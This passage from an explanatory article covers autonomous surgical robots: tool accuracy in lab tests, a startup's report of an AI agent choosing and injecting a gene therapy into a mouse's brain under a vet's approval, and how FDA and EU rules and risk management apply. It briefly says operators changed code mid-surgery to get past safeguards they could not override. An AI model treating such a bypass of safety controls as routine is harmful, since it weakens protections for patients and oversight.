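In laboratory tests, the robots' tools strayed from a straight line by 1.30 mm on average, but from a circle by 10.40 mm, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Surgical First*. The larger error could take a tool outside a 5 mm safety margin even if the policy's commands were perfect.

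The startup Exin Therapeutics claims to have gone further with a mouse. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* describes how an AI agent chose a gene therapy and a location in the brain, then controlled the rig that injected it. A vet opened the skull and had to approve every irreversible step, and an emergency stop could cut power to the motors. Even the human operators couldn't override some safeguards, so they had to change the code during the operation. The mouse reportedly recovered well, but this is the company's own account of a single animal, and recovery from surgery isn't evidence that the treatment worked.

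Robots could also start by assisting surgeons. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tests this on artificial organs, with one surgeon working alongside either the robot or human assistants of three skill levels. Using the same surgeon makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the assistant.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators assess a particular device for a stated use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears many surgical robots because their manufacturers have shown that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The manufacturer of a robot that autonomously chooses where to cut would have trouble showing this while most existing systems have no autonomy. New kinds of device need a different regulatory route, and those with the highest risk generally need clinical evidence. The European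 Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, a risk management system and monitoring after the device goes on sale.

Risk management for medical devices considers both the likelihood and severity of harm. A count of contact steps, like the cost in Reach, leaves out severity. A manufacturer would have to distinguish a scrape on fatty tissue from a cut artery, estimate how often each could happen, and explain what the robot or surgeon would do about them.

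Averaging a benchmark score over several training runs is a fair way to compare learning methods, but a hospital would use the policy from only one run. If nine policies are safe and the tenth cuts an artery, a regulator can't tell from the average which one is in the robot. Verification is more useful because it applies to a specific network. If the manufacturer retrained the network, it would have to verify the new policy.
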